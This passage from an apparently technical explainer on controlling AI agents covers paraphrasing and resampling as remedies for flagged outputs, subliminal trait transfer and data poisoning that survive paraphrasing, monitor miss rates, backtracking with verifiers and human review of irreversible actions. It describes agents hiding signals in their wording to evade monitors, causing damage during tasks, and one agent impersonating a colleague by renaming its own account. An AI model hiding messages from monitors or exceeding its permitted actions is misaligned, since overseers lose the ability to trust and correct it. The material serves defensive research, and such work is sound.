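For text written by a model, one reconstruction doubled the overlap with the original. Human writing was harder to recover because its wording is less predictable to language models. The method also worked on GPT-4's paraphrases, which were absent from the reconstruction model's training data, partly because GPT-4 had kept more of the original words. But training was essential. When the team just asked GPT-4 to reverse its own paraphrases, the best of 100 attempts scored 0.23, barely above the 0.21 of the paraphrases themselves.

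These results are consistent with the information limit on paraphrasing, because the reconstruction model sees only the paraphrase. It learns how a particular kind of writer usually expresses an idea and how paraphrasers usually change it. This lets it restore some of a text's typical style, which Rivera Soto and colleagues used to help detectors recognise machine-written text after paraphrasing. On the Reddit texts, the best detector's score rose from 0.77 to 0.89, where 0.5 is chance. An operator who paraphrases a confidential message to conceal its exact wording should therefore expect a determined reader to recover some of that wording.

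### Traits passed on through paraphrases

The information limit covers only secrets in the original message. The paraphraser's own word choices can carry information about the paraphraser, and another model trained on its paraphrases can even acquire one of its traits.

Gisler, He and Qiu (2026), in *You Didn't Have to Say It like That*, demonstrated this with GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model. They instructed one copy, the teacher, to love a particular animal and had it paraphrase 1,000 sentences about unrelated subjects, such as how microscopes magnify small objects, about 15 times each. They then trained a fresh copy, the student, on 10,000 of the paraphrases and asked it 50 questions about its favourite animal, 200 times each.

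The control was another student, trained on paraphrases by a teacher with no instruction about animals. The student whose teacher was told to love dolphins named dolphins 19.1 percentage points more often than the control did. The difference was 11.1 points for eagles, but only 2.6 for elephants and 2.1 for wolves. The 3.6-point difference for owls could have been chance.

The team filtered the paraphrases heavily to exclude hidden references to the animals, which would be the natural explanation for the result. A model scored each paraphrase for faithfulness from 0 to 1, and the team discarded everything at or below 0.95. They also removed any paraphrase that contained a word from the animal's list, such as "ocean", "swim" or "fin" for dolphins. A second, newer model then rechecked samples of the paraphrases the first had accepted in the dolphin and eagle experiments, and rejected only about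 2% of them. Most of those rejections had nothing to do with animals. For example, one paraphrase had changed "sonic booms" to "sound barriers".

A further experiment makes it even less likely that the meaning of the paraphrases explains the effect. The teachers paraphrased sentences that disparaged their favourite animal, for example by calling dolphins vicious bullies. The students' preference for dolphins still rose by 18.1 points, and for eagles by 12.8. Paraphrases of the same sentences by a neutral teacher had no clear effect, so frequent mentions of dolphins can't explain the result. The dolphin-loving teacher occasionally softened an insult, as when "brutal predators" became "fierce hunters", but the second check found a softened or reversed meaning in only 0.3% of the accepted paraphrases.

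The evidence is narrow because it comes from one model acting as both teacher and student, and only two of the five animals produced a strong effect. No people checked the paraphrases, so subtle differences in meaning might remain. A preference for dolphins is harmless, so the experiment does not show whether a dangerous trait would pass on in the same way.

### A replication and a proposed mechanism

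A few months later, Blank, Bhatia and colleagues reproduced the basic effect with a different model and animal in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026). They instructed Llama 3.1 8B to love tigers and had it paraphrase general-purpose training examples. A student model trained on the paraphrases came to prefer tigers.

They also proposed a mechanism. While a model processes text, it represents the text internally as long lists of numbers, called activations. The team ran the same inputs x with and without the instruction to love an animal, and averaged the difference in the activations h:

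$$v = \text{average over } x \text{ of } \big[h(\text{instruction},\, x) - h(\text{no such instruction},\, x)\big]$$

The result, v, is a steering vector. Adding it to an ordinary model's activations can make the model behave as if it had received the instruction. Blank and colleagues argue that training on the teacher's outputs gives the student a similar vector.

The main tests used number sequences instead of paraphrases. When the vector v was removed from the teacher's activations but the instruction was left in place, the student acquired almost none of the preference. Adding v without the instruction was enough to pass the preference on. Cancelling the corresponding change inside a trained student removed more than half of the acquired behaviour. A single vector reportedly also explains most of the transfer through paraphrases.

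This account explains why some traits fail to transfer. For four of the 16 animals compared, adding the vector directly had no effect on the model's preferences, and none of those four preferences passed to a student. The same might be true of owls in GPT-4.1 nano, but outside researchers can't inspect that model's activations to find out.

It also suggests why the effect rarely transfers between models. A steering vector changes what a model writes about, which filters can catch, but it also shifts small details of wording in ways specific to that model, which filters miss. A student with the same starting weights can reproduce those details by learning the same vector, but a different model cannot, because it represents concepts differently.

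The mechanism does not explain all of the effect. Preferences passed on when the team used low-rank training, which takes less compute because it adjusts only a small set of added weights, but not when the team trained all of the model's weights. The effect was also much weaker in a small Gemma model than in Qwen.

### Reading a message and training on thousands

None of these experiments shows that a paraphrase can pass a trait to an agent that only reads it. Reading a message does not change a model's weights, but the student models in the dolphin experiment were trained ten times on each of 10,000 paraphrases.

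The number of messages matters because weak patterns add up, as they do with model fingerprints. Suppose a neutral paraphraser picks "quick" over "fast" half the time, and one with a certain trait does so 52% of the time. A single choice is almost no evidence of which paraphraser made it. But over 10,000 choices, the one with the trait would pick "quick" about 5,200 times, which is four standard deviations above the 5,000 expected from the neutral one. Training can pick up a pattern like this even if no individual message looks unusual.

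The more likely harm to an agent that reads one paraphrased test report is a missing hedge or a wrong figure, and the operator can look for both by comparing the paraphrase with the original. Checking every message for accuracy isn't enough when a model trains on the paraphrases, because accurate paraphrases passed on the preference for dolphins.

Both risks are present when a company trains a model on its agents' logs. Gisler and colleagues suggest keeping track of which model produced each text and testing that model directly for unwanted traits. If the proposed mechanism is right, using a paraphraser built on a different base model from the one being trained should also help. But paraphrasing is not a reliable way to clean a suspicious training set. Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) found in *Phantom Transfer* that poisoned training data can keep its effect even when another model paraphrases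 every sample.

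## Choosing between resampling, paraphrasing and stopping

A response to a flagged output works only if it changes what causes the harm. Resampling helps when most of the model's samples are harmless, and paraphrasing helps when the wording causes the harm. If neither applies, the operator has to stop or fix something outside the output, such as a misleading document or a faulty plan.

| Harm | Does resampling help? | Does paraphrasing help? | What else the operator needs |
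|---|---|---|---|
| Occasional harmful action | Usually | No, the reworded command does the same thing | A monitor that checks before execution, and a low limit on draws |
| Persistent harmful action | No, extra draws only give the monitor more chances to miss | No | A corrected input, another model or a person |
| Signal in wording | Only if the monitor notices it and the next draw lacks it | Mostly, even if nobody has noticed it | A filter for invisible characters, and a standard layout |
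| Signal in choice of content | Only if the monitor notices it and the next draw lacks it | Very little | Fixed forms or short summaries that leave less to choose |
| Abusive tone | Often | Yes, unless the insult is the content | A check of both tone and meaning |
| False claim | Only if the claim varies between draws | No | The test log or another trusted source |
| Flaw in code | Sometimes | No, if the program behaves the same | Tests and several kinds of analysis tool |
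| Harm spread over several steps | Rarely, because it replaces only one step | No | A monitor that reads the whole history, and a way to undo earlier steps |

### Three harms worked through

Many agent failures vary between runs, which favors resampling. *AeroCopilotBench* (2026) tests language models on aircraft emergency procedures in a simulated cockpit. Twelve models attempted each of 73 tasks three times, and 30.6% of the 876 model-task pairs had both successes and failures. When a model omitted a required step in a failed run, it carried out that step in one of its other two runs 44% to 89% of the time, depending on the model.

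*No Task Fails Every Time* (2026) reports a similar pattern for damage by agents, with no task leading to damage on every run. More capable models caused damage on only one of twenty tasks, compared with seven for less capable models, but about half the runs on that one task did damage. Suppose a single command has that harm rate, h = 0.5, under the earlier monitor (m = 0.2, f = 0.05). Allowing one redraw raises the share of tasks completed harmlessly from 47.5% to 68%, but also raises harmful releases from 10% to 14%. That may be acceptable for a command that is easy to undo, but not for deleting a backup.

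A flaw in code is harder to judge, because a model's overall flaw rate doesn't show whether another draw will help. In *The Illusion of Safety*, Mahmud, Sikder and colleagues (2026) had three open models write three C++ programs for each of 851 competition problems. Tools that monitor a program as it runs found memory or arithmetic errors in 9.3% of the models' programs that compiled, compared with 2.6% of human-written ones. For each model, the rate differed by at most 1.8 percentage points between the three sets of programs. But the rate could be this steady whether the flaws recur on the same problems or appear on different ones with each draw.

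Some flaws probably persist through resampling. *Extracting Recurring Vulnerabilities from Black-Box LLM-Generated Software* (Kordonsky, Levi and colleagues, 2026) examined web applications written by six newer models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude 4.5 Opus. The same kinds of flaw recurred when the researchers reworded the request and when the model built a different type of application. If a model regularly writes insecure login pages, another sample from it will often have the same weakness, so a different model is a better source for the replacement.

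Resampling code also needs a check that can find the flaw. In the study by Mahmud and colleagues, 1.8% of the models' programs that passed every test still had an error the runtime tools could detect. Those tools and a mathematical search for errors flagged 1,817 programs in total, but only 120 were flagged by both. The results differed partly because the mathematical search was often inconclusive and because it covers inputs that the problems rule out. An operator who requires code to pass both checks will miss fewer flaws but reject more good programs, and resampling can make up for some of those rejections.

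When a reply is abusive, the choice between paraphrasing and resampling depends on whether the operator trusts the rest of it. Suppose a customer-service model gives correct refund instructions 90% of the time, and a paraphraser preserves them 98% of the time. If someone has confirmed that the instructions in a rude reply are correct, paraphrasing leaves a 2% chance of an error, while resampling has a 10% chance. If nobody has checked them, the paraphrase is wrong about 12% of the time, compared with 10% for resampling, because the original may already be wrong and paraphrasing can introduce new errors.

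Some abuse survives rewording. *ylmmcl at Multilingual Text Detoxification 2025* (2025) describes a system that reliably removed swear words, for example by cutting a profane demand for something "right now" to just "right now". But when a message pressed someone to describe their body, the system replaced a crude word with a polite one and left the demand in place. *Text Detoxification* (2025) reports the same weakness and notes that even human annotators can struggle to recognise such toxicity. The pipeline in *LLM in the Loop* (2025) therefore rewords the text, checks that the content is the same, and then checks for toxicity. It discards texts that the model can't reword, which is equivalent to abstaining in a deployed service.

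### Flagged messages or every message

Resampling lowers the harm rate only because the monitor selects which messages to replace. Replacing every message with a second draw would leave the rate at h. Paraphrasing changes the wording of any message it receives, so it can remove a signal that nobody has detected.

Suppose that 2 of 1,000 messages carry a signal in their wording, and the monitor has a 10% chance of flagging each of the two. Paraphrasing only the flagged messages removes 0.2 of these signals on average, and there is an 81% chance that it removes neither. Paraphrasing every message can remove both, but it requires 1,000 rewrites.

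If the monitor also flags 5% of ordinary messages, paraphrasing only flagged messages takes about 50 rewrites. That is 250 rewrites for each signal removed, compared with 500 when the software paraphrases every message, but this policy leaves nine in ten signals untouched.

Paraphrasing also damages some honest messages. If 1% of paraphrases change something important, paraphrasing all 1,000 messages spoils about ten to remove hidden signals from two. This makes sense only if a hidden signal would do much more harm than an ordinary mistake, or if a later check catches most of the mistakes. An operator can also paraphrase every message only on the channels where a signal would matter most, such as the one between an agent that tests software and an agent that releases it.

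### Resampling first, then paraphrasing

Combining the two remedies can address a false claim that varies between draws as well as a signal in the wording. For each message, the software would follow these steps:

1. Draw a message, score it, and resample if the monitor flags it, up to a low limit.
2. Store the accepted message where the recipient can't read it, and paraphrase it.
3. Compare the paraphrase with the stored original. If the meaning has changed, paraphrase the original again, and abstain after a few failures.
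4. Score the accepted paraphrase with the monitor before releasing it.

In the earlier worked example, with h = 0.1, resampling with up to two draws reduces the share of false reports from 10% to 2.25%. Suppose that 3% of paraphrases change a report's meaning and the comparison misses a fifth of those. About 0.6% of the paraphrases that pass will be wrong, and the total share of wrong reports rises to almost 3%. Without the comparison, it would be about 5%.

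Paraphrasing before the first score would hide evidence from the monitor, because a paraphraser tends to smooth out threats, odd repetitions and strange formatting, all of which can reveal that something is wrong. *The Erosion of LLM Signatures* (2025) used this effect deliberately to test whether a detector could distinguish research ideas by people from those by language models. It put the texts through five stages of summarising and paraphrasing to remove the stylistic cues that detectors easily pick up.

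If paraphrasing raised the monitor's miss rate from 0.2 to 0.4, a model with h = 0.1 would release harmful outputs 4% of the time under blocking instead of 2%. The operator would also lose evidence that an agent is hiding signals in its reports and may need investigating, because the paraphrases would look clean. Storing the originals lets a reviewer examine them later.

Commands don't need steps 2 to 4, since a faithful rewording can't make them safer.

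### Harm over a long task

Small risks add up when an agent takes many actions. If each action has a 0.1% chance of releasing harm even after monitoring and resampling, and the actions are independent, then over 200 actions

$$P(\text{at least one harmful release}) = 1 - 0.999^{200} \approx 18\%$$

Keeping the total risk to 1% would require a risk of about 0.005% per action, twenty times lower. Small improvements are also valuable. At 0.1% per action, harm becomes more likely than not after about 690 actions, and halving the risk doubles that number. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) makes this argument about ordinary accuracy, but also finds that a model's accuracy per step changes over a long task.

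Real errors also tend to cluster. Suppose 1% of sessions have a 10% risk on every action and the others have none. The average risk is still 0.1% per action, and a session of 200 actions still averages 0.2 harmful releases. But only 1% of sessions contain any harm, and those contain about twenty harmful actions each. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of agents on long tasks, treats independent errors as a useful baseline but describes outcomes closer to the clustered pattern, in which a run either goes well or derails badly. Stopping a session after several flags is much more valuable if harm clusters.

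Resampling the latest action leaves earlier ones unchanged. *AgentS4D* (2026) looked for evidence of unsafe behaviour at several stages of an agent's work, such as planning, using tools and delivering the result. Of 4,461 unsafe runs, 97.7% had evidence at two or more stages. In 818 runs, the delivered result contained no such evidence, so a monitor that read only the final answer would have missed the evidence from other stages.

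Harm may also be hard to recognise in any single step. *Reassembling Distributed Risk* (2026) trains agents to stop when a series of requests adds up to something harmful. Its training set leaves out cases where earlier actions had already caused the harm, because a better next action could no longer prevent it.

A resampled output can also carry over an earlier mistake. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) traced the causes of 95 failed runs by teams of agents. In the larger of its two collections of runs, the fault typically entered about a fifth of the way through. An agent or a tool detected a problem in 29 of the 95 runs, but no response completely removed the faulty belief or plan. The agents typically chose a different next action but kept the belief that had caused the problem, so the problem returned in another form.

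Wang and colleagues judged that restoring the agent's own state to just before the fault would have been enough in 35 runs. In 56 others, the fault lay in the plan, the task description or a rule about when to stop, and they expected a restored agent to repeat it. They didn't rerun any agents, so resampling the plan might have worked more often than they assumed. A language model did all the annotation, and no person checked it systematically.

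### Backtracking with an imperfect verifier

Going back is much easier before the output is complete. A process verifier scores a partial draft by estimating the probability V that it will pass the final check if the model continues as usual. Software can use these scores to choose each next step instead of waiting to reject a complete output.

Verifying each step can take far fewer draws than resampling complete outputs. Suppose an output has 20 steps and half of the model's choices at each step are wrong. Only about one complete output in a million is then correct. *On the Query Complexity of Verifier-Assisted Language Generation* (Botta, Li and colleagues, 2025) shows that with a perfect verifier at every step, the model needs only about 40 draws, two for each step.

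Real verifiers make errors, and small errors can grow over a long output. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues, 2025; ICLR 2026) demonstrates this with a model that writes random strings of a, b and c. A string is acceptable if it contains no c, so a and b should be equally common. The verifier rejects every c but overrates any draft that ends in a by a factor of 1 + ε. If ε = 0.1, the software chooses a about 52.4% of the time instead of 50%.

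| Length of string | Overlap with the correct distribution |
|---|---|
| 10 | 94% |
| 100 | 81% |
| 1,000 | 45% |
| 10,000 | 2% |

No single choice looks wrong, but the software ends up sampling from an almost entirely different set of strings. The difference generally grows with ε√H, where H is the number of steps, until the two sets have almost no strings in common.

If a verifier's scores lag one step behind, its score for a new draft doesn't reflect the newest step, so it can't help the software choose that step. The software then does no better than the model alone. But it can still use the score to tell whether the previous step was a mistake, which is useful if it can go back.

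The method that Rohatgi and colleagues propose, VGB, adds this ability. At each turn it either extends the current draft y by one step a or deletes the latest step. It chooses between these moves at random, with weights

$$\text{go back: } V(y) \qquad\qquad \text{add } a\text{: } p(a \mid y)\,V(y, a)$$

where p is the model's own probability for the step. If V is accurate, the weights for all possible next steps add up to V(y), so the software goes back as often as forward. Suppose instead that a draft scored 0.8 but its continuations average only 0.2. The software then goes back 80% of the time, which corrects the earlier overestimate. (Half the time it makes no move at all, a technical device that the proof needs.)

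The main guarantee holds if every score for a partial draft is within a factor of 1 + ε of the true value and the final check is exact. The operator can then bring the distribution of finished outputs as close as they like to the correct one, however long the outputs are. Errors in the intermediate scores slow the process but don't accumulate. The time needed grows roughly with H³, where H is the output length, and a small change reduces this to H². This is slow for long outputs, but far better than resampling complete outputs, which can take time exponential in H.

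A second theorem drops the exact final check and requires the scores to be accurate only on average, but its guarantee is much weaker. It limits how far the probability of most outputs drawn from the correct distribution can fall below the right level. With H = 100 and almost perfect scores, the limit for 90% of those outputs still allows them to be 48,000 times too rare.

For a safety monitor, the "correct" distribution in the first theorem is the distribution of outputs that pass the final check. Resampling complete outputs with no limit on attempts would produce the same distribution, so the release formula still gives the share of harmful outputs. Backtracking finds acceptable outputs faster, but it can't stop the monitor from accepting harmful ones.

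The experiments are small. In one, a model with half a billion parameters wrote test cases for a Python function. VGB matched the correct distribution of lengths more closely than step-by-step selection did, but did no better on two other measures. VGB also produced more coherent sentences when the model had to avoid the letter "e". These gains mostly required extra computation.

Botta and colleagues measured how much it helps to go further back. They trained a small model to complete sequences of balanced brackets and returned it to points just before known mistakes. Continuing from there gave a correct sequence 33% of the time. Deleting one more symbol first raised this to 37%, deleting four raised it to 59%, and deleting eight to 79%. The visible mistake often had an earlier cause, much as in the failed agent runs.

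### When to ask a person

All of these methods erase text that has had no effect yet. *Revisable by Design* (2026) distinguishes what an agent knows from what it has changed in the world. Software can always roll back the agent's knowledge by shortening its context, but it can only partly roll back the changes. Wang and colleagues describe an agent in a simulated company that had to ask a colleague named Alex Turner a question. The agent renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to someone else, and spent its last 81 turns waiting for a reply. Rolling back its context would have ended the wait but left the account renamed.

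*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sets three conditions for fully reversing an action. Someone must have recorded the previous state in full, the agent or its user must have the authority to restore it, and no outsider may have seen or acted on the change. Sending a confidential document fails the third condition immediately, since deleting the message doesn't make the recipient forget it. Even when all three conditions are met, a crude restoration can do damage. In the paper's tests, restoring a saved copy of a file also erased edits that someone else had made since.

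The choice also depends on how difficult or expensive an action is to reverse. In an example from *Cost-Sensitive Reversibility of Non-Deterministic Actions* (2026), a shopping agent can freely add an item to a cart but may need approval before placing an order that is expensive to return. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) adds that all of an action's consequences must be reversible, because reverting a file on one computer does not retract a software release. It recommends more independent review before actions that are harder to repair.

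A simple calculation shows where to draw the line. Let p be the chance that an action is harmful, q the chance that a reviewer stops it if it is, L the loss that remains after any possible repair, and c the cost of the review. Asking a person is worthwhile when

$$p\,q\,L > c$$

Suppose a review costs $5 of someone's time, and the reviewer stops 17% of dangerous actions, as the testers of Claude Code did early in a session. For an unflagged action with a 0.1% chance of harm, asking for a review is worthwhile only if the loss would exceed about $29,000. If the reviewer stops only 5%, as the testers did after 50 or more prompts, that threshold rises to $100,000. For a flagged action with a one-in-63 chance of harm, the threshold is about $1,900 if the reviewer stops 17%. If the operator can undo the action for $50, asking isn't worthwhile in any of these cases.

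An irreversible action with serious consequences should go to a person at the first flag, without resampling. In the earlier mixture of persistent and ordinary inputs, a second draw after one flag had a 9% chance of releasing a harmful output, which is too high for an action like deleting the only backup. If the possible loss is large enough, the action should go to a person even without a flag, because the monitor may have missed something. If no person is available, the software should not take the action.

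This need not produce many approval requests. Waghmare and Sufi's rules would have triggered 1,904 of them across 1,209 recorded harmless agent runs, or about 1.6 per run. The rules would also have paused the attacker's action in all 29 attacked runs where the researchers could identify it. A simpler rule based only on whether a tool reads or writes would have paused it in 18 of those runs, with nearly as many approval requests. Pausing it in the other 11 required treating a request for a web page as a possible leak.

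But it is often unclear how reversible an action is. When Sufi reviewed 148 of the draft ratings with help from an AI system, 75 stayed the same and 67 moved to a class that is harder to reverse. An operator who is unsure whether an action can be undone should treat it as irreversible until someone has tested the recovery.
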